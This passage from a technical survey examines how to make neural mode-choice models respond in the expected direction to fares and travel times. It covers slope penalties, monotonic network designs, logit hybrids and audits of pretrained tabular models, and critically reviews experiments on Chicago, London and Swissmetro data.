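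Such a limit does restrict how fast errors can grow. If the true utility and the network's utility both have constant $L$, and they differ by $e$ at some training point, they differ by at most $e+2Lr$ at distance $r$ from it. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (2024) proves that for any target function there is a ReLU network that approximates it without varying more sharply, and derives a bound on the error outside the data. Ordinary training may not find such a network, however. The bound $e+2Lr$ is also weak for the railway. With $L=1$ per pound, going £6 beyond the data allows an extra error of 12 units of utility, enough to turn a train share of 0.1% into one above 99%.

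A Lipschitz limit can enforce a direction if the designer adds a linear term. If a network's output changes by at most $L$ per pound of fare, the output minus $L$ times the fare never rises as the fare increases.

### Probability, utility or log-likelihood

Feng and colleagues also tried penalties on the slopes of the utilities and of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. With two options, and a fare that affects only the train's utility $V$, the three slopes are

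$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial x}=P(1-P)\frac{\partial V}{\partial x},\qquad \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial x}=(1-P)\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}.$$

The slopes of utility, probability and log-probability have the same sign but very different sizes. In the train-fare network, the utility slope is 0.5 at both £4 and £20. The probability slope is 0.018 at £4 and only 0.004 at £20, where the predicted share is 99%. The slope of $\log P$ is 0.48 at £4 and 0.004 at £20. A penalty on probability or log-likelihood is therefore weakest where the prediction is least plausible. The log-likelihood version also needs an observed choice, so it can't use invented trips.

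A utility penalty can fail in an ordinary deep network because the train fare can also affect the car's utility. If a fare rise of one euro lowers the train's utility by 0.1 and the car's by 0.3, the train's utility has the right slope, but the train's share still goes up. Penalising the probability would catch this, and making each option's utility depend only on that option's attributes would prevent it.

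### Repairing the train-fare network

The network's utility for the train is $V(x)=-x+w\max(0,x-3.5)$, with $w=1.5$. At a £4 fare its slope is $w-1=0.5$, so a penalty on a positive slope there is $\lambda\max(0,w-1)$. While $w>1$, the derivative of this penalty with respect to $w$ is $\lambda$, so the penalty lowers $w$ by $\eta\lambda$ at each training step with learning rate $\eta$, in addition to any change from the ordinary loss. Once $w$ reaches 1.0, the penalty is zero.

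| Fare | Train share, $w=1.5$ | Train share, $w=1.0$ | Train share, $w=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| £10 | 43.8% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| £20 | 99.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

When $w$ is 1.0 or below, the predicted share no longer rises with the fare. Lowering $w$ to 1.0 barely worsens the fit. In the earlier example of 1,000 trips, 125 of them above £3.50, suppose that $w=1.5$ fits best. Raising $w$ from 1 would then initially reduce the average loss at a rate of less than 0.0002 per unit. A penalty averaged over the same trips, with $\lambda$ as low as 0.01, would increase at a rate of 0.00125 per unit.

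The penalty does not push $w$ below 1.0, so training will probably stop there, leaving demand flat above £3.50. Flat demand passes the weak regularity test but fails the strong one. A developer who wants demand to keep falling can add a margin, for example by penalising every utility slope above $-0.1$.

### Fares beyond the training data

Correcting the slope at £4 also corrected the prediction at £20, because both fares lie on the same linear piece. If the kink were at £4.50, every recorded trip would lie below it, where the slope is $-1$. The penalty would be zero for any value of $w$, and predicted demand could still rise with the fare above £4.50. A penalty on training trips therefore controls the direction of the response at very high fares only if some of those trips lie on the outermost linear piece.

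This is an inference from Xu and colleagues' extrapolation theorem, which shows that the slope approaches a limit in each direction but does not cover penalties. In their experiments, networks became almost linear soon after leaving the data, so a penalty near the edge of the data should often help. But if the slope there is only slightly negative, a small change farther out can make it positive. With several inputs, the network also has many outermost pieces. Raising the fare for a high earner on a slow route may lead to a different piece from raising it for a student on a fast one, and the training trips would have to reach both.

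Haj-Yahia and colleagues create artificial trips with evenly spaced values of a cost or travel time, and fill in the other inputs by averaging over real trips with similar values. The artificial values can go beyond the observed range, and a trip at £10 would reveal the kink at £4.50. Far from the data, it is better to penalise the slope of utility than the slope of probability, which can be close to zero there.

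In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) also check whether the trained network responds in the expected direction. They define a region by choosing a range for every input. At each training step, they draw 1,024 random points from the whole region and penalise slopes with the wrong sign at those points. After training, they search for the worst slope anywhere in the region. In a two-layer ReLU network, the slope depends only on which units are active, so the search is an optimisation problem with an on-off variable for each unit. If the worst slope has the right sign, the network is certified for the region.

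Exact searches become impractical with around a thousand such variables, although a solver that stops early can still give a valid bound. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time. This is enough to certify the whole network but stricter than necessary, because a network can respond correctly overall even if some pairs of layers do not. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the region, but it is still much stronger than a spot check. In a network that predicts reoffending, Liu and colleagues found a case where changing any one of the constrained inputs moved the score in the expected direction, but changing several together moved it in the opposite direction.

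### Choosing λ without target data

Feng and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by balancing fit and regularity on held-out cheap trips, even for their test on expensive ones. This required no target data, but as noted earlier, cheap trips are a poor guide to the best $\lambda$ for expensive ones.

Invented trips allow a better check. The railway company could train a network at each of several $\lambda$ values, measure each network's fit on held-out cheap trips and its share of wrong slopes on invented expensive ones, and choose the smallest $\lambda$ that removes nearly all the wrong slopes. Liu and colleagues automate a stricter version of this procedure by raising $\lambda$ and retraining until the network passes certification.

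If the company also wants evidence about accuracy, it can imitate the shift, for instance by training on fares up to €15 and validating on fares from €15 to €20. That helps only if the step from €20 to €80 resembles the step from €15 to €20.

Values of $\lambda$ do not transfer between set-ups. If a penalty sums over invented trips, doubling the number of trips doubles the penalty's weight. Switching from probability to utility also changes the size of every slope.

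### Comparing predictions with a fitted line

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, argue that penalties on individual slopes lack a reference for the correct trend. In each training batch, their method fits a straight line to the network's own predictions as a function of the constrained input. It then sorts the predictions and compares each increase between consecutive predictions with the increase along the line. The penalty is $\max(0,\Delta g-\Delta f)^2$, averaged over the batch, where $\Delta f$ is the network's increase and $\Delta g$ is the line's.

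This penalises some correct responses. Suppose the predictions are 0, 8 and 10 at inputs 0, 1 and 2. They rise at every step, but the fitted line rises by 5 each time, so the second increase, of 2, counts as a violation. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the line can introduce bias when the true relation is curved. More seriously, if the predictions fall in a straight line when they should rise, the fitted line falls with them and the penalty is zero, because the formula does not check the sign of the slope. Neighbouring predictions also usually come from cases that differ in their other inputs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of one input.

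Salim and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on ride-hailing trips in Chicago. They split the data randomly and did not test on a shifted domain. On the Chicago data, the best of five penalty weights reduced the squared error in 19 of 20 combinations of network and input. But the results varied erratically with the weight. For one input, the simplest network had an error of 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with $\lambda=0.2$ and 21.0 with $\lambda=0.4$. Picking the best of five such results would often show an improvement by chance, so the 19 improvements are weak evidence that the penalty itself helped.

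### Networks that cannot respond the wrong way

A hard constraint holds for every input, so there is no need to choose where to apply a penalty. The simplest design, described earlier, gives the fare a minus sign and uses non-negative weights and activations that never decrease. Ordinary methods can train this network if it uses the absolute value or the square of each weight.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network with ReLU activations and non-negative weights can represent only convex functions. As the fare rises, the train's utility can then fall steeply at first and more gently later, but not the other way round. The network therefore can't learn that travellers hardly mind fares up to €15 and then quickly switch to the car. If the first-layer weights on an input such as income are unconstrained, utility can rise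 or fall with income, but the relation must still be convex.

Sigmoid activations avoid this restriction, but they bound the network's output, so it eventually stops responding to the fare. Sartor and colleagues alternate ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0,z)$. ReLU is flat on the left and its mirror image is flat on the right, so together they can form a step. They prove that four layers of this kind can fit any non-decreasing function at any finite number of points. Strict alternation still bounds the output, because a ReLU layer's values are never below zero, which gives the mirror-image layer after it a lower limit as well as an upper one. In their final design, the sign of each weight determines which of the two activations applies, and the network can continue a trend beyond the data.

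*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) extends the same guarantee to networks that learn a separate curve for each connection. The method currently constrains all inputs at once, and the paper leaves constraining only some of them for future work. The railway needs to constrain only some inputs, because it has no reason to require that train use always rises or always falls with income.

A lattice network replaces the weights with a table of values. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes a lattice as storing the output at the points of a regular grid and interpolating between them. If each stored utility is no higher than the one at the next lower fare, the utility can't rise with the fare anywhere on the grid, while its relation to income can take any shape the grid allows. Even with only two grid points per input, a lattice needs $2^D$ values for $D$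 inputs, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty, so practical designs combine many small lattices. The grid also covers a limited range of fares. If it ends at €20, the company must either treat an €80 fare as €20, which makes demand flat above €20, or extend the grid to fares where the data determine none of the values.

*Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2019) obtains a more flexible curve by integration. An ordinary network $h$ produces a slope, and a final activation makes it positive. For the railway, the train's utility could be

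$$V(x,z)=b(z)-\int_0^{x}h(t,z)\,dt,$$

where $x$ is the fare and $z$ contains the traveller's characteristics. Since $h$ is always positive, utility always falls with the fare, and the curve can have almost any decreasing shape. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) uses such an integral with the other features as free inputs. Each prediction requires a numerical integration. Constraining travel time as well is harder, because if $h$ depended freely on travel time, the integral could rise with it. Adding a separate integral for time solves this but excludes interactions between fare and time.

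All these designs still extrapolate the size of the response at €80. The value of time is also harder to obtain than with a logit, because it must be computed from the slopes for each trip.

### Logits with a neural part

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, keep the logit's formula and use a network only for its coefficients. In their model, TasteNet, the network takes a traveller's characteristics $z$ and returns that person's sensitivity to cost and time:

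$$V=a+\beta_{\text{fare}}(z)\cdot\text{fare}+\beta_{\text{time}}(z)\cdot\text{time}.$$

To fix the coefficient's sign, TasteNet passes the network's raw output $r$ through $-\exp(-r)$ or $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-r)$. The exponential version makes the coefficient negative for every person. For example, an output of 3 becomes about $-0.05$. The ReLU version can also give zero, so it prevents demand from rising with the fare but allows a traveller to ignore the fare. Training fits the network and the rest of the logit together.

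Every traveller then has a value of time, $\beta_{\text{time}}/\beta_{\text{fare}}$, provided the fare coefficient isn't zero. The network can find complicated differences between people that an analyst might miss. But TasteNet's utility is linear in the fare, so one more euro lowers a given person's utility by the same amount at €5 and at €100. For incomes outside the training data, the coefficients are extrapolations, so they can have the right sign but be far too large or too small.

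Wang and colleagues, whose audit found wrong responses in pretrained networks, combine such a network with an ordinary logit. The pretrained network first predicts a list of choice probabilities, $q(x)$. A small correction network $g$ turns this list into an adjustment to each option's utility:

$$V_k(x)=\beta\cdot\phi_k(x)+g_k(q(x)),$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ contains the attributes in option $k$'s logit utility. Training has two stages. With the correction set to zero, the researchers fit the logit coefficients $\beta$, forcing those for cost and time to be negative. They then freeze $\beta$ and train only $g$.

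By their first proposition, this preserves the logit's trade-offs exactly, as long as $q$ stays fixed when the fare changes. The correction then does not change either, so the utility's slope with respect to the fare is just $\beta_{\text{fare}}$. With the coefficients of the earlier logit example, $-0.05$ per euro and $-0.75$ per hour, the value of time stays at €15 an hour, whatever $g$ has learned.

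The second proposition shows why the logit must be frozen. Suppose the fare can be worked out from $q$, and $g$ is flexible enough to use it. If both parts train together, the fare coefficient can change from $-0.05$ to $-0.02$ while $g$ subtracts the missing 0.03 per euro. Every utility stays the same, so the two versions fit the data equally well, but the logit now implies a value of time of €37.50. The starting point of training determines which version it returns.

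With $q$ held fixed, the pretrained network improves predictions for observed trips but adds nothing to the estimated effect of a fare rise. If the original logit has the wrong value of time, so does the combined model. The guarantee also does not cover comparisons between separate trips. If the company enters a €40 trip and an otherwise identical €80 trip as new cases, the pretrained network produces a different $q$ for each, and the combined model can predict a higher train share at €80.

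## Travel-choice experiments with constrained networks

Feng and colleagues tested their slope penalties on travel surveys from Chicago and London, including on trips that cost more than any in the training data. On those trips, the penalties corrected the direction of most responses to price. They also improved an ordinary network's predictions, by a lot in Chicago and a little in London, but worsened the Chicago predictions of TasteNet, the hybrid of a logit and a network.

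### Two surveys, three samples

The Chicago survey, from 2018 and 2019, has 26,099 usable trips, 70% of them by car. The London survey has 81,086 trips, and Londoners rely more on public transport. The models predict whether a traveller drives, takes public transport, or walks or cycles. Their inputs are travel times, costs and a few facts about the traveller, such as the number of cars in the household.

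For the in-domain tests, the researchers drew a large random sample (7,000 trips for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing) and a small one (800, 200 and 500) from each survey. For the out-of-domain test, they sorted 10,000 trips by cost, trained and validated on the cheapest 80%, and tested on the rest. Their summary statistics show that the Chicago trips were split at a driving cost of $11.41 and the London trips at a public transport fare of £2.90. The researchers describe the sorting variable as driving cost, but the ranges of driving costs in the two London parts overlap almost completely.

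The ordinary network has four hidden layers of 100 units. Feng and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and averaged the results. Their main measure of prediction is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities the model assigned to each traveller's actual choice. Values closer to zero are better, and a confident mistake lowers the total sharply. A log-likelihood of −1,352 on 2,000 trips means that the model typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 51%.

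### Results on random samples

The table compares the ordinary network, the same network with a penalty for probability slopes that are wrong, and a linear logit. Log-likelihoods from the large and small samples are not comparable because the test sets differ in size.

| Sample | Model | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | Strong regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, large | Ordinary network | −1,351.9 | 72.9% | 88.8% |
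| | With penalty | −1,344.3 | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| | Logit | −1,426.3 | 71.8% | 99.8% |
| London, large | Ordinary network | −1,292.0 | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| | With penalty | −1,288.6 | 72.9% | 99.4% |
| | Logit | −1,366.9 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Chicago, small | Ordinary network | −375.1 | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| | With penalty | −367.9 | 70.3% | 98.5% |
| | Logit | −380.2 | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| London, small | Ordinary network | −322.6 | 73.7% | 90.4% |
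| | With penalty | −328.8 | 72.0% | 99.9% |
| | Logit | −331.2 | 74.6% | 99.8% |

With 7,000 training trips, the penalty removed nearly all the irregular responses without worsening the predictions, but it hardly improved them. In Chicago, the typical predicted probability of the actual choice rose from 50.9% to 51.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that with this much data, an ordinary network may be regular enough without a penalty.

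With 800 training trips, the ordinary Chicago network was much less regular, and its ten copies differed widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Adding any of the three directional penalties (on the slopes of probability, utility or log-likelihood) raised strong regularity to 98.5%. The penalties did not improve every measure, although Feng and colleagues write that they did so for the ordinary network on small samples. In London, the probability penalty worsened the log-likelihood from −323 to −329, and the log-likelihood penalty worsened it to −335, below the logit's −331. Only the utility penalty improved it, to −318, but in Chicago that penalty lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 67.6%. A developer with so few trips could expect any of the penalties to make responses more regular, but not necessarily to improve predictions.

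Past a certain point, stronger penalties brought little benefit. In the small Chicago sample, increasing the weight of the utility penalty from 0.1 to 100 worsened the log-likelihood by 4.8% and raised strong regularity by only 2 percentage points.

The norm-based penalties, which shrink all slopes regardless of sign, did not help. In the large Chicago sample, they lowered strong regularity from 88.8% to between 70.6% and 85.7%, depending on the version, and slightly worsened the log-likelihood. Feng and colleagues then left these penalties out of the small-sample and out-of-domain comparisons.

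When TasteNet used a ReLU as a hard constraint to prevent positive cost coefficients, its weak regularity on the large Chicago sample was 100%, but its strong regularity was only 42.6%. Apparently the ReLU often set the cost coefficient to exactly zero. With an exponential function instead of the ReLU, strong regularity was 99.9%.

### Results on the most expensive trips

The ordinary networks became far less regular out of domain. Strong regularity fell from 88.1% on the training trips to 31.7% on the expensive ones in Chicago, and from 73.6% to 18.5% in London. Few of these failures were flat responses, which pass the weak test. On average, the ordinary network predicted more use of an option when its cost rose, and so failed even the weak test, on 51% of the expensive trips in Chicago and 79% in London.

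| Model | Chicago log-likelihood | Chicago strong regularity | London log-likelihood | London strong regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −1,356 | 31.7% | −1,138 | 18.5% |
| With probability penalty | −1,244 | 85.7% | −1,110 | 96.8% |
| With utility penalty | −1,168 | 92.3% | −1,108 | 97.9% |
| With log-likelihood penalty | −1,232 | 86.5% | −1,112 | 90.7% |
| TasteNet | −1,486 | 100.0% | −1,221 | 31.3% |
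| TasteNet with utility penalty | −1,901 | 97.8% | −1,171 | 87.2% |
| TasteNet, exponential constraint | −1,995 | 96.9% | −1,150 | 98.2% |
| TasteNet, ReLU constraint | −2,315 | 93.3% | −1,182 | 24.8% |
| Logit | −2,026 | 98.4% | −1,302 | 98.0% |

All three penalties made the ordinary network much more regular on the expensive trips in both cities, even though they acted only on the cheaper ones. We would expect this if many expensive trips lie on the same linear pieces of the network as the costliest training trips. The transfer was incomplete, however. In Chicago, the probability penalty left almost no wrong slopes on the training trips, but strong regularity fell from 99.8% on those trips to 85.7% on the expensive ones.

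The utility penalty gave the best log-likelihood in both cities. One likely reason is that it stays strong when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, while the other two penalties can weaken there.

Accuracy changed much less than log-likelihood. With the utility penalty, it rose from 78.3% to 78.9% in Chicago and from 77.7% to 79.4% in London. The Chicago increase is about 12 of the 2,000 test trips, so most of the gain in log-likelihood must come from better probabilities rather than more correct predictions. A small number of trips could be responsible. If the ordinary network gave the actual choice a probability of 0.1% on 41 trips and the penalised network gave it 10%, that would account for the whole improvement in log-likelihood from −1,356 to −1,168.

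The Chicago gain is more than four standard errors, too large to be explained by differences between the ten copies. The London gain is a little over two standard errors. These standard errors reflect only the randomness of training, and a different set of test trips could change the results further.

The London results also show why in-domain scores are a poor guide for choosing a penalty. On the cheap validation trips, the utility penalty worsened the log-likelihood from −699 to −714. Feng and colleagues also looked at regularity, but a developer who looked only at the log-likelihood would have rejected the network that did best on expensive trips.

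### Regular models with poor predictions

In Chicago, the logit responded in the expected direction on 98.4% of the expensive trips but predicted far worse than the ordinary network, whose responses were less regular. The logit's accuracy was 72.2%, almost the same as the 72.6% on its training trips. But the typical probability it gave to the actual choice fell from 51% to 36%, which means it was much more confident when it was wrong.

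A linear utility can produce stable accuracy alongside a falling log-likelihood. The expensive Chicago trips took nearly three times as long by train as the cheap ones, 1.77 hours against 0.60 on average, and more than five times as long on foot or by bicycle. If each extra hour lowers utility by the same amount, the predicted probability of a slow option becomes tiny, and each traveller who chooses it anyway sharply lowers the log-likelihood. This explanation fits the results, but Feng and colleagues do not test it.

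The TasteNet results in Chicago suggest that penalties can reduce performance. Without a penalty, TasteNet was already 100% regular, with a score of −1,486 and an accuracy of 75.0%. Each of the three penalties lowered the score, to −1,874, −1,901 and −2,004, and accuracy fell to between 70.5% and 72.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that constraints do not necessarily help a model that is already regular.

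The unpenalised TasteNet may instead have predicted expensive trips better because its training ended early, before its utilities became as steep as the logit's. It fitted the training trips worse than the penalised TasteNets did, with a log-likelihood of −4,848 against about −4,600. Adding a penalty that is never negative can't improve a model's best possible fit, so the unpenalised TasteNet must have stopped well short of its own. Finding out whether the penalty did any harm would require comparing versions that fit the training data equally well.

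In London, where the unpenalised TasteNet was only 31.3% regular, every constraint improved its log-likelihood. The exponential constraint gave TasteNet its best result, −1,150, but the ordinary network scored slightly better even without a penalty. Hard constraints on the direction of the response therefore helped a TasteNet that was often irregular, but its linear utilities still seem to have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

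### Limits of the sorted test

Feng and colleagues present the sorted split as an imitation of moving a policy from one city to another, but it leaves out an important part of such a move. Cost is one of the model's inputs, so sorting by cost produces only covariate shift. Two real cities can also differ in things the data omit, such as parking, street safety or how often employers pay the fare. These differences cause concept shift, which penalising the slope with respect to cost does not address.

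The expensive and cheap parts also differ in more than cost. In London, trips in the expensive part required 1.20 changes of vehicle on average, compared with 0.16 in the cheap part. A network could do badly on the expensive trips because it had seen few trips with changes of vehicle, regardless of what it had learned about fares.

A separate problem with the regularity scores is that the penalised networks were in effect trained to do well on them, since the penalty discourages positive slopes and the score counts negative ones. The improvement on expensive trips still shows that the slopes keep their learned direction at new prices, because the penalty was not applied to those trips. It does not show that travellers would respond as the network predicts. Neither survey can test that, because both record only one choice per trip at one set of prices. The researchers also estimated some of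 the Chicago prices, filling in missing costs from similar trips.

Finally, the experiments cannot separate the benefit of correct slopes from that of regularisation in general. The utility penalty made both networks fit the training trips less closely, and almost any method that does so may prevent overconfident predictions far from the data. Feng and colleagues turned off weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to isolate the effect of their own penalties. This test also left out the norm-based penalties, so it included no network with a generic penalty. The better log-likelihood in Chicago may therefore have little to do with the direction of the slopes.

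### Simulated travellers with known preferences

In a simulation, researchers know the true response to a price change because they set it. Haj-Yahia and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 10,000 choices between a train and a metro. All the simulated travellers were equally sensitive to cost and crowding, but their dislike of travel time and waiting depended on their income, employment and how flexible their commute was. They then trained networks with and without a penalty for effects with the wrong sign.

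The ordinary network implied a negative value of time in 7.6% of cases, although no simulated traveller had one. It also overestimated the average value of time. As the penalty grew, the negative values almost disappeared and the average estimate moved closer to the true value. The fit to new choices stayed nearly constant up to a penalty weight of 100 and worsened sharply above that. So the penalty improved the estimated size of the response as well as its sign, which the survey experiments could not show. But the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The simulation also could not show what happens when the rule enforced by the penalty is wrong, because every simulated traveller followed that rule.

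The researchers also used Swissmetro, a 1998 survey in which Swiss travellers made hypothetical choices between a train, a car and a proposed high-speed line called the Swissmetro. They varied each cost and travel time from 50% to 150% of its original value and checked the direction of the response. In the ordinary network, predicted use of the Swissmetro moved in the wrong direction in 20.6% of cases when its own cost changed, and the penalty reduced this to 1.2%. For driving, the figure fell from 22.5% to 0.1%. Responses to the price of a competing option improved proportionally less. When train fares rose, the ordinary network predicted less driving in 47.8% of cases, and the penalised network did so in 7.4%.

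On test data, the penalty raised accuracy from 70.0% to 71.4% but worsened the average loss from 0.679 to 0.688. Haj-Yahia and colleagues conclude that the penalised network generalises better, because the gap between its training and test losses is smaller. But the gap shrank because the training loss rose from 0.592 to 0.640, so the smaller gap is weak evidence of better predictions.

The size of the response remained uncertain even when the signs were correct. The penalised network and the logit both had almost no wrong signs, but the median value of an hour saved on the Swissmetro was 40 Swiss francs in the network and 85 in the logit. This survey cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the Swissmetro was never built.

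### Pretrained networks and price rises

Other kinds of model can also give irregular responses despite high accuracy. In *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods* (2023), two methods that combine many decision trees predicted individual choices best but estimated behavioural quantities less well than neural networks or a logit. The same problem affects tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables of data. Such a network takes a new survey's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the remaining choices without changing its weights.

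In the survey about wearable devices, Wang and colleagues found that Mitra responded correctly to price in only 45.6% of cases, not much better than the 40.8% already mentioned for TabPFN. The rate depends heavily on the data, and TabPFN reached 96.4% on Swissmetro. *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, an earlier workshop paper by the same team (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports 90.3% for Mitra on Swissmetro and 50.8% on London trips. The team suggests that the networks confuse the traits of people who choose an option with their reasons for choosing it. If wealthier travellers take more expensive trips and also prefer a certain mode, a network may learn to associate higher cost with more use of that mode.

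Errors in individual responses could cancel out when a planner adds up the predictions for a whole population. To test this, Wang and colleagues raised the price of one option at a time by 10% and computed the change in its total predicted share. In 4 of 14 tests, the pretrained network predicted a larger share for the option whose price had risen. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Option with the higher price | Pretrained network | Change it predicted | Change the logit predicted |
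|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in London | Mitra | +0.98 | −0.29 |
| First wearable device | Mitra | +2.97 | −4.78 |
| First wearable device | TabPFN | +4.37 | −4.78 |
| Third wearable device | Mitra | +2.60 | −3.50 |

Even when the networks predicted the right direction of change, the size often differed from the logit's prediction. For a rise in the price of Swissmetro, Mitra predicted a fall of 6.33 points and the logit predicted a fall of 1.56. Without an actual price rise for comparison, the test can identify an implausible direction but not the correct size.

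### The adapter on new people

Wang and colleagues' adapter keeps a logit's responses to price and uses the pretrained network's predictions only as a correction. They tested how much this reduces accuracy, first on new choices and then on people or households absent from the training data. In the tests on new choices, every Swissmetro choice and 80.5% of the London trips came from people who also appeared in the training data. They split the wearables survey by person from the start.

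| Survey and pretrained network | People in the test | Logit | Pretrained network alone | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, Mitra | Familiar | 63.6% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| | New | 64.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| Swissmetro, TabPFN | Familiar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
| | New | 64.8% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| London, Mitra | Mostly familiar | 70.8% | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| | New | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Wearables, Mitra | New | 62.8% | 67.1% | 66.1% |
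| Wearables, TabPFN | New | 62.8% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

On new people, the adapter was between 1.0 points less accurate and 0.7 points more accurate than the pretrained network alone. It beat the logit by 1.5 to 6.8 points, and the 95% interval for this gain excluded zero in every case. The adapter's responses always have the right sign, and ensuring this reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. A network with hard monotonicity constraints, built on Sartor and colleagues' design, lost much more accuracy in London, where it scored 52.6%.

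Much of the pretrained networks' advantage came from having seen the same people before. On Swissmetro, Mitra beat the logit by 14 points when it had seen other answers from the same people and by 5 when the people were new. Each respondent had answered nine questions, so the network could learn a person's habits from some answers and use them to predict the others. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, found something similar with yogurt purchases. TabPFN did poorly when applied directly. After they reorganised the data, mainly to identify which purchases belonged to the same consumer, it beat hierarchical Bayes, a standard method that estimates each person's tastes partly from everybody else's. They still consider classical choice models essential for predicting outcomes under changed conditions. A company entering a new city would usually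 have no record of its future passengers' earlier choices, so the results on new people are more relevant to it, although even those people came from the same survey.

### When the pretrained prediction changes

The adapter guarantees the logit's trade-offs only while the pretrained network's original prediction stays fixed. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of letting the network make a new prediction after the price rise. On Swissmetro, the total response became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, close to what the pretrained network predicted alone. The value of time for a typical choice differed from the logit's by 10% to 38%. For driving in London, the adapter had the same wrong sign as the pretrained network, predicting more driving at a higher cost in 8 of 10 repetitions. In the other three tests where the pretrained network had the wrong sign, the adapter had the right sign.

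Holding the prediction fixed avoids these errors, but the adapter's changes in total share were then only 48% to 90% as large as the logit's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which pushes many probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a given change in utility has less effect.

The guarantee also preserves any error in the logit. The adapter's estimate of the value of an hour saved on London public transport was £1.76 in the workshop paper and £19.80 in the later paper, 11 times as much. Both figures match the logit's exactly, as the theorem guarantees. The workshop paper used a sample of 10,000 trips and the later paper used the full survey, but the later estimate varied by only about £0.30 between resampled training sets. Sample size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the researchers probably specified or fitted the two logits differently. A planner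 deciding whether a faster train is worth its cost could reach opposite conclusions from the two models, even though both have perfect regularity.

### Moves between real cities

Transport researchers were applying choice models from one place to another long before they used neural networks. *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) traces this work to the 1970s, when many expected a model that captured the true causes of behaviour to work elsewhere with the same coefficients. Later studies found that the coefficients almost always needed some adjustment.

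Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, applied logit models estimated in Amsterdam to Manchester. They surveyed 358 people in Amsterdam and 337 in Manchester about whether they would commute by shared electric car or bicycle instead of their usual mode. They tested the Amsterdam coefficients unchanged, which usually works poorly in such studies, and with three kinds of adjustment. Multiplying the coefficients by a common factor improved predictions for individuals, and re-estimating each option's constant improved the predicted total shares. The best model combined both adjustments with constants that varied randomly between people. The adjustments require some data from the new city, so this is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

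Their coefficients for shared bicycles show why a common factor can help. In the simpler logit, an extra minute of travel lowered utility by 0.03 in Amsterdam and 0.06 in Manchester, while an extra euro or pound lowered it by 0.34 and 0.62. Both effects are about twice as large in Manchester, so multiplying the Amsterdam coefficients by a single factor brings both close to their Manchester values. Dividing the time effect by the money effect gives similar values of time in the two cities, roughly €5 and £6 an hour.

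The shared-car coefficients were harder to transfer. Among people who usually drove, the coefficient for the shared car's cost was 0.14 in the Amsterdam model, though this was not clearly different from zero, and −0.26 in Manchester. Because the signs differ, multiplying by a positive factor cannot turn one into the other. Applying the Amsterdam model unchanged would have predicted that Manchester drivers prefer a more expensive shared car. A sign constraint would have prevented this prediction, but it could not have determined the Manchester value.

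Training on several cities can reduce the drop in performance when a model is applied to a new city. *Multi-task learning of daily work and study round-trips from survey data* (2018) describes a model of when people arrive at work and at home. The model was trained on all but one of a set of city surveys and tested on the one left out. Scores fell by 5% and 4% for La Roche-sur-Yon and by 3% for Arras. Some other scores rose, partly because trips from a single city are more alike than trips from the whole set.

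Data from elsewhere can also help when a model has little other information. *Graph RAG as Human Choice Model* (2025) describes a simulator in which a language model predicts how people travel and for how long. Fifty reference records from San Francisco improved its predictions for Cambridge, and vice versa, but local records helped more.

Applying a model to a later period may be easier, at least over a few years. Haj-Yahia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Chapleau and others, whose machine-learning model worked about as well on a survey taken five years after the one it was trained on. The available options and infrastructure had not changed much in that time. Transport planners often forecast 20 years ahead, and such stability is much less likely over that period.

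The most discouraging results come from Abdullah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *School travel mode choice in two medium-sized south Asian cities*. They trained models, mostly based on decision trees, to predict how children travel to school in Kandy in Sri Lanka and Sahiwal in Pakistan. Each model was much less accurate in the other city, and the size of the drop depended on which city it was trained on. The transferred models gave too much weight to costs and less weight to distance.

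In both cities, a higher cost for a mode was associated with continued use of it. Abdullah and colleagues interpret this as necessity, since families without a good alternative keep paying. A penalty based on the law of demand would push a network away from this pattern. As in the earlier rush-hour example, that would be right for predicting the effect of a fare rise. But it could make the network worse at predicting which children take the bus today, unless the data also show which families have no alternative.

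## Penalties that ask for the same behaviour in every training domain

A slope penalty requires knowing which way the outcome should move when an input changes. For many inputs, nobody knows this. For example, there is no general rule for how a pneumonia score should change when one pixel gets brighter. If the training data come from several domains, a developer can instead compare the domains and penalise whatever differs between them. The railway company is in this position, with trip records from five cities and none from the sixth.

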